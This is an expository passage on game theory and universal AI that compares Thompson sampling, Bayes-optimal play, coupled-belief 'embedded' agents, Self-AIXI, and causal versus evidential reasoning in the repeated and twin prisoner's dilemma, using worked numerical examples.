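A Thompson sampler uses Bayes' rule to update his beliefs, but he does not maximise expected reward under them. When the builder draws "88", he bids 85 for seven weeks, although he is 95 per cent sure that this will lose. Bidding 85 for all seven weeks costs him 26.1 in discounted profit if the bids lose and gains him 50 in the long run if they win, so on average he gives up 0.95 × 26.1 − 0.05 × 50 = 22.3. A Bayes-optimal builder who considered a trial would plan to stop after one failed bid, but he would reject even this shorter trial because it would cost him 2.25 on average.

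The difference can be larger. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe a slot machine with one safe arm that pays slightly less than 1 and n other arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Suppose n = 100, the safe arm pays 0.95 and γ = 0.9. The Bayes-optimal player always pulls the safe arm and loses 5 over the first 100 rounds, compared with someone who knew the best arm. Every machine a Thompson sampler could draw has an arm that pays more than the safe one, so he searches for the winning arm. He loses about 50 in the search, even if he spends only one round on each arm.

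Thompson sampling can also be almost the same as Bayes-optimal play at the start. The oracle-based class contains the player's own mixture ξ, so he can include ξ among the environments he samples, with a prior weight of 0.99. Evidence never changes this weight, because ξ already averages the predictions of all the others. He then follows a Bayes-optimal strategy in 99 per cent of his stretches, and the convergence theorem still applies because every environment keeps some weight. Against grim trigger, he will probably defect much later than an ordinary Thompson sampler. Discounted to the first round, the loss from such a late defection is small, but when he defects, he loses the full value of future cooperation.

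## What changes when a player's own choice is evidence about the others?

A player who defects against grim trigger changes what the other player does in later rounds, but not in the same round, because they choose simultaneously. Kalai and Lehrer's players also have *decoupled* beliefs, meaning they assume that their current action is no evidence about the others' current actions. A player with *coupled* beliefs treats his own choice as evidence, so his forecast of the others' current actions depends on his own.

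Coupled beliefs can be reasonable when players resemble each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two ways this resemblance can arise. The players may have a shared origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model or two organisms with genes in common. Or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a similar problem. In the extreme case, the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, a player faces an exact copy of himself. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, but a player learns what his copy does by making his own choice.

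### Cooperation in a single round

Suppose a player of the one-round prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will match his action with probability c, whichever action he takes. With the rewards used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one defects), he expects

cooperate: 3 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 3c

defect: 1 × c + 4 × (1 − c) = 4 − 3c

Cooperating is better when c is above 2/3. Against an exact copy, c is 1, and he compares 3 with 1.

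If a player's beliefs are decoupled, he expects the other player to cooperate with the same probability q whatever he does himself. His expected payoff is then 3q from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every q.

More generally, let x be the probability that the other cooperates if the player cooperates, and y the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. The expected reward is 3x for cooperating and 1 + 3y for defecting, so the player should cooperate when x − y is above 1/3. A player who is 95 per cent sure that the other will cooperate regardless should therefore defect, while one with x = 0.4 and y = 0 should cooperate. The threshold depends on the rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so x − y must be above 1/2, or c above 3/4.

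### One model of the player and his environment

In that framework, a player has beliefs about *universes*. A universe λ combines a strategy for the player with an environment, so it assigns probabilities to his own actions as well as his percepts. His prediction ρ is a weighted mixture of universes.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 is equally likely to run the same program as he does or an unrelated one. He also thinks that any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This gives four universes:

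| player 1 | player 2 | prior | if player 1 cooperates | if player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| cooperates | defects | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| defects | defects | 3/8 | 0 | 3/4 |

Both actions are fixed in every row, so neither player causes the other's choice. The actions are linked only because player 1 doesn't know which row he is in, and his action rules out two of them. With c = 3/4, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 1.75, so he cooperates.

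In general, he updates his weights on his own action a before predicting the percept e:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

An ordinary Bayesian player skips the first step and updates only on percepts. An *embedded best response* is a strategy that maximises expected discounted reward when percepts follow ρ(e | h, a). These probabilities in effect define the environment the player believes it faces, and the embedded best response is Bayes-optimal in that environment.

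The fraction in the first formula is undefined if ρ gives the action probability zero. The player therefore needs a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that ρ must give positive probability to every history and every action after it. Including one universe in which everything happens uniformly at random is enough. The player can then work out what to expect from an action he is almost certain he won't take.

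The coupling strength of a universe is the logarithm of its prior weight divided by the product of the separate prior weights of its strategy and environment. In the table, this is ln(3/8 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.41 when the actions match and ln(1/8 ÷ 1/4) ≈ −0.69 when they differ. The average is 0.13, and would be zero if his beliefs were decoupled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that coupled beliefs predict at least as well, on average, as the decoupled beliefs made from the same separate weights. But this average uses the player's own prior, so a player who overestimates his similarity to others has no such guarantee.

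A preference for simple explanations favours coupling. Suppose a program's prior weight halves with each extra binary digit. Two players who independently run the same 100-digit program get a weight of about 2^(−200), while a universe that uses one program for both gets about 2^(−100). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of this kind, over all programs, is always coupled. The proof doesn't show that the coupling is strong enough for cooperation. A universe in which the other player runs the same program and then does the opposite, like Nachbar's evil twin, needs only a slightly longer description than one in which both players act alike.

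### Subjective embedded equilibrium

In a subjective equilibrium, each player acts optimally on beliefs that are right about everything he observes. A *subjective embedded equilibrium* replaces the optimal strategy with an embedded best response. Each player's ρ must give the correct probabilities for his own history, now including those of his own actions. In the ε-version, his forecasts must be within ε of the true distribution in total variation distance.

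*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a convergence theorem like Kalai and Lehrer's. Suppose the players know the repeated game, have perfect monitoring and follow embedded best responses. Suppose also that each player's beliefs have a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round T such that, from any later round on, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. With private observations, the same holds for a correlated version of this equilibrium, in which the players' private histories act as the signals.

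The grain of truth is harder to guarantee here because the actual universe contains the player's own strategy. Changing his prior may change his best response, and with it the universe he has to predict. One solution in the paper extends reflective oracles to universes. The other uses a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers queries about a mixture of programs that can consult the oracle. The inductor discards the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns it to possible outputs. However, the second solution requires all players to share one prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

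In an exact equilibrium where both players are certain to cooperate, ρ gives defection probability zero, so it no longer determines what would follow a defection. The definition therefore treats ρ as the limit of predictions that still have some uncertainty. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, and let δ shrink to zero. Defection by one player then always implies defection by the other, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A sequence in which player 1 alone defects with probability δ has the same limit on the path of play, but player 1 would then expect a payoff of 4 from defecting.

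If the completed beliefs are decoupled, a subjective embedded equilibrium is also an ordinary subjective equilibrium, and in a known repeated game it produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. With coupled beliefs, even a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can have a subjective embedded equilibrium in which both players cooperate, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

The two subjective concepts coincide when players don't know the game. An ordinary player can then believe that his environment copies his action, and if he does, he will cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this belief gets the causes wrong and is harder to justify by simplicity. In this general setting, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium of either kind for some beliefs, so the concept alone excludes very little, and any predictions about what players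 will do have to come from their priors.

*Embedded equilibrium* is stricter, because all players must use the same account of how their strategies depend on each other. This account determines what each should expect after an action that has probability zero. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium does. In a known repeated game, players who start with the same ρ approach the play of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

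### Which priors lead to cooperation?

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players care only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of later punishment. Each believes with probability α that the other is an exact copy with the same deterministic strategy, and with probability 1 − α that the other's strategy is drawn independently from a common prior.

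Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from this prior produces the actions seen so far. As long as the players' actions have matched in every round, the probability of a copy is

κ = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

A copy is certain to match, while an independent player matches with probability m. If an independent player would cooperate next with probability q, then x = κ + (1 − κ)q and y = (1 − κ)q. So x − y = κ, and with our rewards each player cooperates when κ is above 1/3.

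Suppose that, under the common prior, a strategy defects forever with probability 1/2. It starts cooperating for good in round 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A tiny weight on all other strategies supplies the grain of uncertainty and hardly affects the numbers. The table shows κ at the start of each round if both players have always defected.

| | α = 0.15 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.30 |
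|---|---|---|---|
| round 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| round 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| round 3 | 0.22 | 0.35 | – |
| **first cooperates in** | never | round 3 | round 2 |

If both players have α = 0.25, they defect twice and then both cooperate. Only 1/16 of independent strategies would have done the same, so κ jumps to 0.84 and they cooperate forever. If both have α = 0.15, κ never rises above 0.26 and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria.

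A small difference between the players can prevent cooperation. If one player has α = 0.25 and the other has α = 0.30, only the second cooperates in round 2. Both then learn that they are not exact copies, so κ falls to zero and they defect forever, although each would have ended up cooperating with a player who shared his α. A belief that the players are only approximately similar could survive some mismatches, but a player's own choice would then be weaker evidence about the other's.

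### Self-AIXI

A player can also predict his own actions without treating them as evidence about others. Catt and colleagues introduced such a player, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. He has a mixture ξ over environments, which he updates on percepts, and a separate mixture ζ over strategies he might be following, which he updates on his own actions. In each round, he picks the action with the highest value, assuming that he will act as ζ predicts from then on.

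Suppose he knows he is facing grim trigger, has γ = 0.9, and expects to defect in every round after this one. Defecting now is worth 13 in total discounted reward, as before. Cooperating now and defecting from the next round is worth 3 + 3.6 + 8.1 = 14.7, so he cooperates. The same happens in the next round. As he sees himself cooperate, ζ gives future cooperation more weight, and the estimated value of cooperating rises towards 30. He ends up with the optimal strategy without planning more than one action ahead.

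This doesn't always work. Suppose a builder can buy scaffolding for 3 and use it next week on a job that pays 10. If he thinks he would take the job with probability only 0.2, buying the scaffolding is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1.2, so he doesn't buy it. But he would certainly take the job if he had the scaffolding, so buying it would actually be worth 9 − 3 = 6.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches the behaviour of AIXI, but only under assumptions that exclude such cases. One assumption is that unusual actions don't lead to situations where the player's predicted behaviour is much further below the optimum than usual. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this assumption fails for mixtures that include all programs and give more weight to simpler ones. An embedded player doesn't need the assumption if he plans further and further ahead as the game goes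 on.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* also calls assumptions in the original proof unjustified. It proposes that the player take a random action with a small probability, and proves that his strategy is then close to optimal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise notes that Self-AIXI has to explore enough to learn about its environment.

Another assumption was that ζ gives enough weight to the strategy Self-AIXI follows. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of strategies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues did so using reflective oracles. A program with access to the oracle can choose Self-AIXI's actions just as it can choose Bayes-optimal ones, so a mixture over all oracle-computable strategies gives Self-AIXI's strategy positive weight.

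Self-AIXI still defects against an exact copy, because his own action changes only his beliefs about himself.

### The causal objection and the evidential reply

Supporters of *causal decision theory* think a player should defect against a copy, because they judge an action by what it causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites Gibbard, Harper and Lewis for this view. On this view, the player should treat his choice as an intervention from outside and leave his beliefs about the other's choice unchanged, because his choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't cause it. In the example with four universes, player 2 then cooperates with probability 1/2 regardless of player 1's choice, so cooperating is worth 1.5 to player 1 and defecting 2.5. Player 1 gets 1 more by defecting, whatever player 2 does.

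The subjective environment σ_i supports this reasoning because it holds the other player's actual strategy fixed while player i considers his options. If a copy will cooperate, defecting has a value of 4 in σ_i, so mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium.

*Evidential decision theory*, which Jeffrey and Ahmed defend, recommends the action a player would most want to learn he had taken. A player who knows that he faces an exact copy knows that he won't get 4, so the causal calculation gives weight to an outcome he can rule out. The two remaining outcomes pay 3 and 1. An evidential player still carries an umbrella, because once he has seen the forecast, his decision to carry it gives him no further evidence about the weather. His private history can't screen off the link to a copy in this way, because that link runs through a decision he hasn't yet made.

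According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Ahmed constructs cases where causal reasoning leads to inconsistent choices over time. Spohn defends a related equilibrium concept using a theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes.

The paper adopts the evidential rule partly because it opens new routes to cooperation and partly because current AI models learn conditional probabilities, from which the effects of interventions are hard to infer. The second reason is about how such systems can be built and doesn't show that evidential choices are rational. The rewards don't settle whether they are, because two evidential copies earn 3 each and two causal copies earn 1 each, but a causal player earns 4 against an evidential player who mistakes him for a copy.

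### Can coupled beliefs survive an independent opponent?

Suppose the player with α = 0.25 in the repeated game meets someone who always defects. He cooperates in round 3, earns 0 instead of 1, and learns that he isn't facing a copy. He defects from then on, so he loses only one unit of reward because of his false belief.

Suppose the player's opponent defects twice and then cooperates forever, whatever the player does. The player sees what he would see from a copy of himself, so he still believes with probability 0.84 that his opponent is a copy. He therefore expects 1 + 3 × 0.16 ≈ 1.5 from defecting. He cooperates forever and earns 3 per round, when he could earn 4 by defecting.

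The two cases differ because even a grain of truth corrects a player's forecasts only for the actions he takes. If he kept taking both actions often enough, his forecasts after each would approach the truth. The players in fact choose independently given the history, so x − y would shrink to zero. But if he stops defecting, nothing corrects his belief about what would happen if he defected.

A player's forecasts can fit the evidence perfectly even if the other player doesn't seem to match his moves. Suppose the other tosses a fair coin every round to decide whether to cooperate. The player cooperates and correctly expects the other to cooperate half the time, but he thinks the other would cooperate only 10 per cent of the time if he defected. Cooperating is worth 1.5 and he expects 1.3 from defecting, so he always cooperates and never finds out that defecting is worth 2.5.

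A more patient player might run a test. Suppose he has seen two rounds of mutual defection followed by mutual cooperation, and again believes with probability 0.84 that he faces a copy. If he defects once and the other is a copy, both lose 2 in that round and can then resume cooperating. If the other cooperates independently, the player gains 1 in every round from then on. The test is worthwhile when

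0.16 / (1 − γ) > 0.84 × 2

which requires γ above about 0.91. The test works because a copy would decide to run it in the same round. If two copies explored by tossing separate coins, their actions would often differ, and they could wrongly conclude that they were unrelated.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open how to adapt Thompson sampling and similar methods to coupled beliefs.
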